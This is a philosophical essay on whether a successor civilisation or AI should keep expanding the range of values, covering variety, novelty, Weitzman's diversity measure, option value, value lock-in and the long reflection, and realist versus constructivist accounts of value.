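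In his best argument, MacAskill asks what you would choose if you could live for an extraordinarily long time. He expects most people to choose many kinds of wonderful experience over one perfect experience repeated endlessly, even with a guarantee that they would never feel bored. If variety is good within a life, he argues, it is probably good across lives too. That step is doubtful, because a person with a varied life has all of its experiences, whereas nobody experiences the differences between two strangers' lives. The copies in Homogeneity all live the same life, but that life could be long and extremely varied.

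He admits that variety is often useful, and that people who are unsure what is good should want a mixture in case their favourite turns out to be worthless. Even allowing for both, he still finds Homogeneity worse. His theory therefore gives diminishing returns to more of the same kind. In a simplified version, and ignoring any effect on similar kinds, an amount *x* of welfare of one kind contributes

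*x* ÷ (*x* + 1)

to the value of the world. Three units of a single kind contribute 0.75, but one unit each of three kinds contributes 1.5. No kind can ever contribute more than 1, so if the number of kinds is finite, the world's value has a ceiling. A successor that had already realised every kind of good life in abundance would gain almost nothing by continuing to expand.

### The same excellent experience for ever

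In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, using all the resources within its reach. Yudkowsky offers this as an example of a future that loses nearly all its value because one human value is missing.

He says more about that value in "In Praise of Boredom", an essay from the same month, which MinibearRex (2013) later summarised on the forum LessWrong. People don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, although they do both constantly, but they do want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game repeatedly. Changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make it a new game. Yudkowsky suggests that we should seek novelty between these extremes, in activities we can still learn from.

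Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. It would have reason to try new things, since it might otherwise miss better ways of getting what it wants, but it would explore only while the expected gain exceeded the expected loss. Suppose a mind has a million days to live and knows an activity worth 10 points a day. Each untried activity takes a day to test and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 11 points a day. Otherwise it is worth zero, and no activity is worth more than 11. Each test gives up about 10 points and brings an expected gain of a thousandth of a point for every remaining day, so testing is worthwhile while more than about 10,000 days remain. On average, the mind will find an 11-point activity after a thousand days and repeat it for the other 999,000.

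Competition might force a mind to keep innovating for longer, but then it would value novelty only as a means of survival. Yudkowsky thinks humans are different because evolution gave us boredom to make us explore, and we now want novelty for its own sake.

The replayed future may therefore seem bad only by human taste. Edmund Law, who translated King's book, argued that a being fixed in one state, however excellent, would sink into a kind of insensibility that only change could cure. That is a good reason to give humans novelty, but it doesn't apply to a mind that enjoys the billionth replay as much as the first. *Against Against Boredom* objects to removing boredom from people because this would improve their feelings but not their well-being. Since the objection is to removing boredom, it doesn't cover a successor that never had the capacity for it.

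Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than this. He thinks the replaying mind's future is nearly worthless by human values, the only values we have to judge it by, even if the mind is happy. In the same way, a person can condemn a cruel society even if everyone in it enjoys cruelty. But the successor could judge us by its own values too. In "In Praise of Boredom", Yudkowsky imagines aliens so easily bored that they look at one day in one human life and ignore the rest of humanity. If we can condemn the replay by our taste, they can condemn most of human history by theirs, and Yudkowsky can prefer our taste only because it is ours.

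The thought experiment also removes novelty and variety together, and presumably friendship and learning too. Suppose the replaying mind instead cycled through a million excellent experiences, including friendships and discoveries, and forgot each cycle before starting the next. Nothing would be new after the first cycle, but this future seems much less bleak than replaying a single experience. So a good part of what seems missing from the replay is variety, or the particular goods that a varied life contains.

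We can also hold variety fixed and change only novelty. Suppose two worlds contain the same thousand kinds of excellent life for the same length of time, with the same number of people living each kind. In the first world all the kinds exist from the start, and in the second they appear one after another. The second world has far more novelty after its beginning, but it is hard to see why that makes it better, unless the people in it enjoy the surprises.

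### Measuring variety by distance

Even if variety is good, we need a way to measure how much of it a successor has added. In *On Diversity* (1992), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to calculate the diversity of a collection from how much each pair of items differs. Each new item increases the total by its distance from the nearest item already present.

Suppose chess and draughts are 1 apart and mountaineering is 10 from both. If we start with chess, mountaineering adds 10 and draughts then adds only 1, its distance from chess, for a total of 11. Adding draughts before mountaineering gives the same total. Sometimes the order matters, as with three items in a row, each 5 from the next. Adding them in sequence gives 5 + 5 = 10, but starting at one end, then adding the other end and finally the middle gives 10 + 5 = 15. Weitzman uses the largest total.

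This solves the problem of near-duplicates in counting options, since the settings of a bicycle lock can all be assigned tiny distances from one another. But the result depends entirely on who chooses the distances. Imagine a world with only chess and mountaineering, and two possible successors, one of which would add draughts and the other rock climbing. A chess player and a climber agree that any board game is 10 from any mountain sport. The chess player thinks draughts is 8 from chess and rock climbing is 1 from mountaineering, while the climber thinks draughts is 1 from chess and rock climbing is 8 from mountaineering.

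| Successor adds | Total by the chess player's distances | Total by the climber's distances |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 18 | 11 |
| Rock climbing | 11 | 18 |

Both applied the formula correctly, yet they disagree completely about which successor has done more. Biologists can base distances between species on DNA, but nobody has a similar basis for distances between values. A successor that set its own distances could therefore make a new shade of pixel count for more than the invention of music.

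In *What to Preserve*, a later paper on conservation, Weitzman warns that preserving diversity is an ill-defined problem until someone specifies how to value diversity. Forethought accepts much the same point about its own theory, in which distances between kinds of experience can themselves be judgements about which variety is worth having. So we can't use the measure to work out what is valuable without first making many judgements about value ourselves. Sandberg's concern for diverse values faces the same difficulty, as do attempts to measure novelty in evolving systems.

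### New diseases and new cruelties

Weitzman's formula does not require the items to be good. A disease unlike any other would greatly increase the diversity of diseases, and a new method of torture would add to the diversity of what people do to each other. Both would also be novel. Defenders of novelty can answer in three ways.

Defenders of novelty can say that it is always good but often outweighed. A new form of torture might be worth −1,000 for its cruelty and +1 for its originality. This correctly implies that it would be bad to invent it. But if a torturer is going to use either an old method or a new one that hurts exactly as much, it also implies that the new one is better by one point, which nobody should accept. The defence is a little more plausible for diseases, because a biologist might regret losing the smallpox virus for ever. But the biologist would miss an intricate organism,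 and nobody misses the illness it caused.

They can say instead that novelty is good only when the new thing is good. A new kind of friendship might then be worth 12 and another friendship of a familiar kind 10, but a new kind of torture would gain no value from being new. Chisholm's example fits this answer, since both the painting and the music are good. Forethought goes further and counts bad experiences separately by the same formula, so three units of misery are worse spread over three kinds than concentrated in one, and cruelty is worse when it is original. Even so, *The Reified Referent*, a reply to the theory, raises the concern that people who value variety will widen the range of experience towards suffering as well as happiness.

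Or they can deny that novelty has any final value, and say that people want new things because they enjoy surprises, learn from them and sometimes find something better. New diseases then pose no problem for their view, but they must also say that Homogeneity is no worse than Variety if everyone is equally well off. That seems wrong to many people, but the intuition is not very secure, because it is hard to picture a billion identical lives without also imagining an observer who sees them all and gets bored.

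The conditional answer is the best one for anyone who wants to keep the expansion criterion, but it changes what the criterion requires. A successor would have to enlarge the range of good things, and we would need to judge whether a new thing was good on grounds other than its novelty. We wouldn't need a complete list of goods in advance, since people can recognise a good they had never thought of, as they presumably did with the first music.

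## Keeping options open as a means to other goods

People who doubt that variety is good in itself can still want a successor to enlarge the range of powers and values, because nobody yet knows which are best. A wide range would be useful in the way a large library is useful to a student who hasn't chosen a subject. Economists have worked out when this kind of usefulness exists and how much it is worth, mostly using parks and forests as examples.

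### Parks that people may never visit

Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964) introduced option value with the example of a private park full of giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay, but still loses money. Weisbrod argued that, contrary to the usual reasoning, such a park can be worth keeping open, because the owner can't charge people who might visit one day and would pay to keep that possibility. If the park costs $1 million a year, visitors pay $900,000, and 100,000 other people would each pay $2 to keep it open, then the park is worth $1.1 million a year. Closing it would be a mistake even if none of those other people ever visited.

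Weisbrod thought option value was large only for things that people want rarely and unpredictably, and that are very expensive to bring back. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, add that there must be no good substitute. They also point out that someone who is certain never to want a thing would pay nothing for the option of having it, though they might pay for the pleasure of knowing it exists. So option value depends on uncertainty. Reiling and Anderson also ask whether a project that destroys a natural area might create options of its own. For example, a dam that floods a valley people might have wanted to walk in also supplies electricity they might want to use.

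### Learning before an irreversible choice

Weisbrod's potential visitors don't know whether they will want to visit. Ten years later, economists turned to people who don't yet know what something is worth but could find out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He argued that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, independently reached much the same conclusion.

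In an example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, keeping a forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and farming the land later is worth 140. If the two cases are equally likely, promising to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if it contains the information and farm the land if it doesn't.

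The same reasoning applies to a civilisation choosing its values. Suppose it can lock in a good that it knows to be worth 10. If it waits, at a cost of 1, it will learn whether an alternative is worth 16 or nothing, and the chances are even. Waiting yields

0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 12

which is 2 more than locking in the first good. The second term is 10 and not 0 because the civilisation can still choose the first good if the alternative proves worthless. If it had to choose today, it should take the first good, because the alternative is worth only 8 on average.

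The gain comes entirely from learning. A civilisation that waited and learned nothing would still choose the first good, and would end up with 9. Learning therefore adds 3, but waiting loses 1, so the overall gain is 2. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes the "quasi-option value", which is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait (here 3), from the overall gain from waiting (here 2).

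Waiting loses 1 and gains nothing if the civilisation already knows that the first good is better, or if it can never find out. This case for expansion therefore requires that there be something to learn about what is good, which people who deny that there are moral truths may dispute. If the civilisation can find out, and the alternative has a chance *p* of being worth 16, waiting yields 9 + 6*p*, which beats 10 only if *p* is more than one in six.

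Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime.

### Kreps's theorem on flexibility

If someone prefers larger sets of options, does that show that the person values options for their own sake? Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options first and a single item from it later, like a diner who books a restaurant today and orders tomorrow. Suppose there are finitely many dishes and the diner can rank all the possible menus consistently. The theorem adds two conditions:

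1. The diner never ranks a menu below a shorter menu made up of some of the same dishes.
2. If adding certain dishes to a menu makes no difference to the diner, adding them still makes no difference when the menu also has other dishes on it.

Kreps proved that such a diner ranks menus as if by the formula

*V*(*A*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> *U*(*x*, *s*)

Here *A* is a menu, *x* is a dish on it, and *s* is a mood the diner might be in tomorrow. *U*(*x*, *s*) is the value of that dish in that mood, adjusted for how likely the mood is. The formula takes the value of the best dish on the menu for each mood and adds these values together.

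Suppose a diner doesn't know which of two moods they will be in. In one mood, fish is worth 3 to them and steak 0. In the other, fish is worth 1 and steak 2. If we add up the value of the best available dish in each mood, a menu with only fish scores 3 + 1 = 4, one with only steak scores 0 + 2 = 2, and one with both scores 3 + 2 = 5. The diner prefers the menu with both, though they will eat only one dish and rank fish alone above steak alone. So people who are unsure what they will want can prefer more options without valuing options as such.

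The theorem doesn't show that they are unsure. Someone who ranks menus just by counting the dishes, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms for freedom require, also meets both conditions. The formula fits this person if we invent one mood for each dish, in which that dish is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing. A menu of seven dishes then scores 7. A diner who doubts their own tastes in this way and a diner who just likes long menus would make the same choices. So if a successor kept collecting options, we couldn't tell from this alone whether it was trying to find out what was good or thought that options were good in themselves.

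Nehring (1999) interprets the uncertainty in Kreps's theorem as people's expectation that things will happen which they can't foresee. This fits a successor better than uncertainty about moods does, because the diner can read the menu, while a civilisation may expect to discover goods that it can't yet describe.

### Value lock-in and the long reflection

For the long future, the irreversible choice is value lock-in. William MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a global lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

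Past rulers have failed to lock in the future they wanted because they died, their successors wanted other things, and rivals or new technology upset their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these obstacles. For instance, a world government could have an AI enforce a constitution and keep copies of the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Rulers could live indefinitely, and people who designed new minds could choose what those minds would value.

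Rulers wouldn't have to secure their power forever at the first attempt. In MacAskill's example, a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40. If a government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halved with each later period, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent, it would have only about half a per cent chance of lasting fifty periods.

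In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an alternative that he and MacAskill call the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as it needed to work out what sort of future is best before committing to one. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) describes MacAskill's related idea of a "viatopia", a temporary state of society that is valuable mainly because people could steer from it towards a near-best future.

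A long reflection might take up only a tiny share of humanity's future. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up a thousandth of one per cent of that time. But if humanity had an extra 1 per cent chance of destroying itself during those years, the expected loss would be about a thousand times greater. This is a good reason to put safety first, as Ord does.

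### Proposals for keeping the future open

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in MacAskill's series, makes four proposals for keeping options open:

- Stop small groups from using AI to seize lasting power, for example by making AIs refuse to help with coups and by buying military AI from several suppliers.
- Delay large claims on resources in space. MacAskill thinks a star system would probably be easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever claimed one first might keep it forever.
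- Make new global institutions explicitly temporary.
- Slow down any intelligence explosion, a period in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast.

The third proposal is the simplest application of option value. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law naturally expires after 19 years. He also cites Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, which several countries set up under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States. But he admits that people could spend huge resources competing for influence at each renewal, which would add to the drawbacks of waiting.

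*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) distinguishes changing when lock-in happens from improving what gets locked in. It also describes a case in which closing options makes people safer. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 (0.99 × 100), while accepting it has an expected value of 95. Accepting would be better if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent.

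Delay can destroy options too. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) argues for at least some early binding agreements, because people's willingness to share changes once they know who will come out ahead. For example, two countries with equal chances of ending up in control of everything might both gladly agree today to take half each, since half the universe is plenty and getting nothing would be a disaster. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share, so if they wait until they know more, they lose the option of making the deal.

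### Once people know what is good

A thought experiment can separate the option-value account from the expansion criterion. Suppose a successor knows with certainty which goods are best and has realised them as fully as possible. Waiting to learn more then has no value, and keeping other possibilities open would only lose value, just as a civilisation loses 1 by waiting when it already knows the answer. The expansion criterion, though, still requires the successor to keep adding new powers and values to remain worthy. If someone thinks the successor may now stop, they valued expansion only as a means to other goods.

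The successor in this test must know both what its goods are and how to protect them. A doctor who is certain that health is good still wants new drugs, because new diseases keep appearing. Likewise, a successor that had settled every question about value might still want new powers to deal with threats. But these powers would be valuable only as means, and the successor would have no reason to seek new values.

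The successor might also learn that novelty or variety is one of the best goods. It would then keep expanding, but only because novelty was on its list of goods, as growth is on Goertzel's.

Probably nobody will ever be completely certain about what is good, but this doesn't justify the demand for endless growth. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of a better alternative falls below one in six. If waiting reduced the value achieved by 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold would be one in 600. A successor that kept learning might eventually find that the chance was below any threshold of this kind, and then it would be right to stop looking even though it could still be wrong.

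The two accounts also differ about what to do now, while people still have a great deal to learn. Under the expansion criterion, a successor that filled the galaxy with new kinds of mind as soon as it could would be doing well. Someone who cared about option value might want it to wait, because the first settlers could fix who owns what. MacAskill's second proposal is to delay this sort of expansion. Having an option also doesn't require using it. A civilisation could archive the designs for a thousand kinds of mind and build none of them until it knew which would have good lives.

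Replacing humanity may be impossible to reverse. If humanity keeps control this century, it can still hand over to a successor in the next, if it survives. If it hands over now and dies out, the successor might later recreate humans, but perhaps without restoring what was lost, just as planting a new forest doesn't restore an ancient one. So option value is a reason to delay succession, unless waiting is likely to make humanity lose the chance to create a good successor.

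### Later choosers who choose badly

All these calculations assume that whoever chooses later will choose well. In Traeger's model, the quasi-option value can never be negative, because the person who learns the facts is the one who decided to wait and still has the same standard of what is best. In the long future, other people or AIs with different values might make the choice.

Suppose the later choosers have a chance *q* of picking the better good, and otherwise pick something worthless. Good choosers get 13 on average and waiting loses 1, so waiting yields 13*q* − 1 on average. This beats locking in a good worth 10 only if *q* is more than 11/13, or about 85 per cent. If bad choosers would instead do something worth −20, *q* has to be more than 31/33, or about 94 per cent. In that case, if the choosers were equally likely to choose well or badly, waiting would yield −4.5 on average,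 which is 14.5 less than locking in the first good.

People sometimes prefer to have fewer options. A man trying to give up smoking may ask his wife to throw out his cigarettes because he expects to smoke them tonight if they are there. His preference violates the first of Kreps's conditions, since he ranks a house without cigarettes above the same house with them.

People in the long future may well make bad choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an immortal dictator who might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to learn it for fear of wanting something different afterwards. Less selfish people could spend their resources on endless temples to a favoured god. More time and knowledge would help only those willing to learn and to act on what they learned.

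MacAskill acknowledges that leaving values open can look reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later, but he notes that a fascist could say the same about communism or liberal democracy. If everyone who is confident in their values locks them in when they get the chance, whoever gets the chance first will decide the future's values, and being first is poor evidence of being right. This is a good argument for a general agreement that nobody may lock in their values. But someone would have to enforce the agreement, and it would have to be very hard to repeal. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this a paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent values from being locked in more thoroughly.

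Which institutions they lock in also matters a great deal. Free speech, elections, and giving power only to honest and compassionate people or AIs might all raise the chance that later people choose well. But those who insist on honesty and compassion have decided, before the reflection begins, that these traits are either good in themselves or reliable guides to what is good. If the later choosers concluded that cruelty was best, most defenders of the long reflection would presumably think that the reflection had gone wrong, not that they had learned something new about what is good.

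## Whether new values are created or discovered

Suppose people reflect for a long time and end up praising cruelty. Saying that their reflection therefore went wrong assumes that there was something to get right. If cruelty is bad whatever anyone thinks, they missed a fact. But if things become good because someone values them, it is harder to say what their mistake was.

The same question affects what it means to expand values. Suppose a successor creates minds that can sense magnetic fields, as some birds can, and over several centuries these minds develop "field music", an art of composing magnetic patterns that humans can't perceive. Philosophers who agree that field music is good for these minds can still disagree about whether the successor made it good or discovered that it was.

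### Truths that nobody made

Realists about value hold that some claims about what is good are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Derek Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. His preferences could be consistent, and he needn't be wrong about how the agony will feel. Yet most people think he has a reason to avoid it that he fails to see. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that there are truths about reasons that don't depend on desires, and he compared them to mathematical truths.

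David Enoch's main argument, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), starts from how people make decisions. Someone who wonders whether to change careers tries to find the better choice, and doesn't feel able to make one choice better just by picking it. Enoch argues that such deliberation would make no sense without truths about what to do. He concludes that since we can't avoid deliberating, we are justified in believing in those truths, much as physicists are justified in believing in electrons because they need electrons to explain what they observe. The comparison is open to doubt. A traveller lost in a desert may be unable to keep walking without believing there is water ahead, but needing that belief isn't evidence of water.

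According to realism, it was already true in the age of the dinosaurs that field music would be good for minds of a certain kind. So if "the range of values that can exist" means the truths about what would be good, nobody can enlarge it, and no successor could be worthy by the expansion criterion. A realist has to take the criterion to mean the range of goods that someone knows of or enjoys. That range can grow, just as people keep playing new games of chess even though the rules fix every possible game.

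Davidad's account of a worthy successor is openly realist. According to Faggella, he defines wisdom as grasping normative facts, just as knowledge is grasping descriptive ones. He makes wisdom the test of a successor, not intelligence, sentience or survival, so he thinks expansion matters only as far as it spreads wisdom. Taken literally, this standard gives no credit for field music itself, because a successor that only knew the music would be good could be as wise as one that composed it. Davidad probably doesn't intend this. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* says his current research aims for AIs that cultivate the wisdom they need to help all beings reach their highest potential, which would require them to act on what they know.

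Davidad also says that every good AI is good in the same way, and he has come to believe that recent models are becoming wise. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 per cent, down from above 70 per cent in 2022. His evidence is largely his own conversations with the models, and he warns that he can't transfer it to anyone else. The AI model Fable 5, which wrote the introduction to that interview under its own name, points out that a model would agree with Davidad if it had grasped something real about goodness, but just as readily if it had learned to reflect what wise-sounding people approve of. A model's agreement therefore shouldn't move anyone towards either explanation.

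### Valuing as the source of value

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people had put value into the world themselves. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, written in the 1880s, the hero says that to value is to create, and describes a spirit that changes from a camel into a lion and then into a child. The camel carries inherited duties and the lion refuses them, but only the child can create new values. A successor that merely rejected human values would still be at the lion's stage. Nietzsche didn't consider all new values equally good, though. He despised the "last man", who wants only comfort, so he was judging values by some standard. Scholars still argue about what he took values to be, and Richardson (2021), in *Replies*, defends his reading against three critics.

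Christine Korsgaard holds that rational choice creates value. Her argument, which she takes from Kant and re-examines in *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), begins with the fact that people treat the things they choose as worth pursuing. If those things are worth pursuing because a rational being chose them, then anyone who pursues anything must regard the power of rational choice as unconditionally valuable. Kant called this power "humanity", but an AI that set its own ends would presumably have it too. On this view, field music became good when the new minds rationally chose to make it, and a successor could add to what is good by creating more beings who choose.

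The argument also protects humans. A mind that values its own ends on this ground has to respect the same power in everyone else, so it couldn't make killing humans good by choosing it. But critics doubt that the argument works. A monarch can make someone a knight without being a knight, and likewise a being might make things valuable without having value itself. Langton (2007) discusses Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in despair and valued neither other things nor herself. If value came from being valued, Maria's own worth would seem to be in doubt, although she surely mattered as much as anyone. Korsgaard can answer that Maria still had the power to choose, even while she cared about nothing. But then the worth of that power doesn't depend on whether its owner values it, a view much closer to realism. Erkan reviews this and other objections in *A Reconstruction of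 Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* and tries to repair the argument.

Sharon Street agrees that value comes from valuers but denies that reason alone sets limits on what they can value. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she points out that evolution strongly influenced what humans care about. Parents love their children partly because parents who did left more descendants. If truths about value were independent of us, evolution might have shaped our beliefs independently of those truths, in which case it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our beliefs were mostly right. Or evolution might have favoured ancestors who noticed these truths, but this is a poor explanation, because loving one's children leaves more descendants whether or not it is good. Street concludes that what is valuable depends on what we already value.

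Enoch replied that we can explain the match between our beliefs about value and the truth if survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, and because survival is good, many of those beliefs were true. A similar explanation might show that AIs trained to please people will often be right about the goods people already recognise. It gives much less reason to trust an AI about a good that nobody recognises yet, and a successor would have to find such goods to expand anything.

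Street accepts the unwelcome consequences of her view. She thinks Parfit's man seems alien rather than mistaken once we imagine in detail how he lives. She also grants that a perfectly consistent Caligula who cared most about torturing people would have reason to torture them, though everyone else would have excellent reasons to stop him. So on her view, anyone who says a successor has enlarged value must also say from whose standpoint, which is close to the idea that value is always value to someone.

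A realist need not give up realism when two groups value different things. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports Timothy Williamson's reply to another of Street's cases, that it doesn't show that both groups fail to state truths independent of any mind. Humans and a successor might use "good" for two different properties and both speak truly. The *Comments* also suggest that knowing such truths may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding what to do. Even if humans knew exactly what was good in each sense, they would still have to decide which to bring about.

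### Values that begin with a practice

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, held that some values come into existence at a particular time, but that nobody can make a thing good merely by approving of it. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) proposed that certain values exist only if a social practice sustains them or once did. People sustain a value when they act roughly as they would if aware of it, and do so because they openly believe that acting this way is worthwhile. They don't need to understand the value well.

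Raz's main example is opera. Opera began in a particular period, and it is partly defined by a standard of success that requires words and music to enrich each other. So the excellence of opera began when opera did. Raz asks whether it makes sense to think that Joseph Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered an excellence that already existed, and he expects readers to say no. Likewise, a clever queen sacrifice was not a fine thing before chess was invented.

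A realist could reply that the practice only gives people access to a value that already existed. Raz accepts this about the beauty of mountains, since people need certain concepts to appreciate it but did not create it. He thinks it is wrong about opera, because the standard for good opera is part of the art form. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since both sides can agree that nobody in the year 1000 could have composed a good opera, and that combining words and music in this way always had the potential to be worthwhile.

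Raz names four groups of values that don't need a practice to exist: pure sensory pleasures, the beauty of nature, the worth of people and other valuers, and many values, such as freedom, that make other values possible. So the bare pleasure of sensing a magnetic field wouldn't need a practice, unlike the excellence of field music. Human beings would also keep their worth even if a successor gave up the practice of respecting them.

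A practice is also not enough to make something good. The practices that gave us friendship gave us betrayal too, and a whole society can value something worthless. Raz says we have to use all the concepts and information we have to argue about which practices sustain real goods. He admits that gaps in our concepts and information could keep us from recognizing some goods, which is a reason for humans not to dismiss field music too confidently.

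In Raz's view, values outlast the practices that create them. The practices behind Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, but its forms of excellence still exist. On this view, if the expansion criterion counted every value in existence, a successor could kill every human being without reducing the count, since values such as that of opera would remain. But Raz also says that the value of a novel nobody will ever read remains unfulfilled, and that there is no point to values without valuers. A sensible version of the criterion would therefore count only the values that someone can still engage with.

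Raz is doubtful about attempts to create values quickly. He says revolutionary visions rarely come true as intended, because new goods need many repeated interactions before they are definite enough for people to pursue on purpose. New values more often emerge when someone likes a variation on the usual form and it catches on, or when people disagree about what a practice requires and one of several equally good interpretations becomes the new standard. So a successor that announced a hundred new arts would have only plans for them. Very fast digital minds would still need the interactions, though they might fit centuries' worth into a week.

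Korsgaard, Robert Pippin and Bernard Williams published comments with the lectures. In *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, Korsgaard (2003) argues that value ultimately comes from humanity's power to set ends, not from social practices. If the successor is a single mind with no society, on Korsgaard's view it might make field music good by rationally choosing it, whereas on Raz's it would apparently need others to practise the art with. Pippin questioned how social dependence works when people take an ironic attitude to their own practices, and Williams largely agreed. In his response, also titled *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2007) returned to the difference between social dependence and relativism. He had insisted from the start that a value, once it exists, applies everywhere and not only in the society that created it.

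### Goods that humans can't appreciate

Field music may be a value that humans already hold without knowing it. Nick Bostrom argues for something like this in "Transhumanist Values", an essay from the early 2000s. Chimpanzees can't understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship, and Bostrom thinks humans may be equally unable to imagine what posthuman life would be like. The lives open to humans are a tiny fraction of the lives that physics allows, so it would be surprising if they included all the best ones.

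Bostrom explains how such goods could be ours using a theory that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1989. In Bostrom's version, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. You might not want it now, because you have never experienced it. A child who hates olives might want to like them after learning how they taste to adults. If humans would want to want field music when fully acquainted with it, it is already one of their values. People could then explore posthuman life without abandoning what they care about, which is roughly what Aaronson hopes a successor would let them do.

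But full acquaintance with field music might require a different brain, and then it isn't clear whose dispositions the theory is describing. Cats can't taste sweetness. If surgeons gave a cat the missing receptors and it came to love sugar, that would hardly show that sugar had been one of the cat's values all along. Or suppose an implant lets Anna see tiny differences between postage stamps and also makes her adore stamps. If the implant counts as acquaintance, almost anything could turn out to be one of Anna's values, because some implant would make her adore it. Bostrom needs a way to separate changes that reveal a good from changes that produce a liking for it. A new sense may come with its own pleasures, so it could be impossible to reveal the good without also producing the liking.

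In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) rejects Bostrom's broader argument that people should become posthuman because that would be better than their present state. Even without that criticism, the argument from chimpanzees shows only that there may be great goods beyond human reach, not that a given successor would find them.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people come to values they can't yet fully grasp. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation course because she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't yet be acting on a full appreciation of it, or she wouldn't need the course. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, while knowing that this isn't the right reason to listen. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a better reason the student will understand only later.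 Someone who takes the same course to impress a client is merely ambitious, because he already understands what he wants from it.

Aspiration is slower than an implant, but it lets the student's partial understanding guide each step and gives her chances to decide that the music isn't worth the effort. Aspiration would be a good way for a successor to acquire new values, much better than changing its goals at random and keeping whatever resulted. It doesn't guarantee good results, since people can work just as hard to love something bad.

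Like More's principles, aspiration fits self-transformation better than replacement. People who build an AI that loves field music are like parents who pay for someone else's lessons. They can be glad that the student will understand something they never will, but they have less reason than the student to think the value was theirs.

### The dilemma for expansion

We can study how values change without deciding whether people create or discover them. In "Axiological Futurism" (2021), John Danaher treats the possible sets of human values as a space, of which any one society occupies a small part, and asks where technology might move us next. He and Henrik Skaug Sætra later described several ways technology can change values, such as adding new options, making a choice easier or harder, and shifting the balance of power in a relationship. Reliable contraception, for example, made sex less risky,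 and many people's views about sex before marriage changed. Such research could help predict what new things a successor would come to prize. But it wouldn't tell us whether those things are good, and a defender of the expansion criterion faces problems whether their value is created or discovered.

Suppose first that valuing things makes them good. Then a successor that learned to love counting blades of grass, an example made famous by John Rawls, would have enlarged the range of value, and so would one that learned to love a new form of cruelty. The grass is the less serious problem, because if a mind loves counting it and harms nobody, we can admit that counting is good for that mind, just as chess is good for people who enjoy it. But expansion then becomes very easy to achieve, as it did with the minds that each love one setting of a bicycle lock.

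Cruelty needs a different answer. Korsgaard can say that a cruel mind fails to respect its victims' power of choice, if the disputed argument for respecting that power succeeds. Street can say that cruelty remains bad by human standards, but then a successor is worthy only by standards that it may reject. Raz has the best reply, which is that the new standards a practice creates do not make the practice good. Bear-baiting was vile, even though it presumably had connoisseurs who could tell a well-matched fight from a dull one.

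This reply would give the expansion criterion a fixed part. To condemn bear-baiting, we need some standards that the practice didn't create, such as the badness of pain or the worth of other beings, and these would limit what any successor could make good. The fixed part could be fairly small, and it need not stop our understanding of more general values from changing. Raz thinks we understand a general value such as friendship partly through its particular forms, so we could learn something about what friendship is from a new form of it. A fixed list that simply included "friendship" would leave out this learning.

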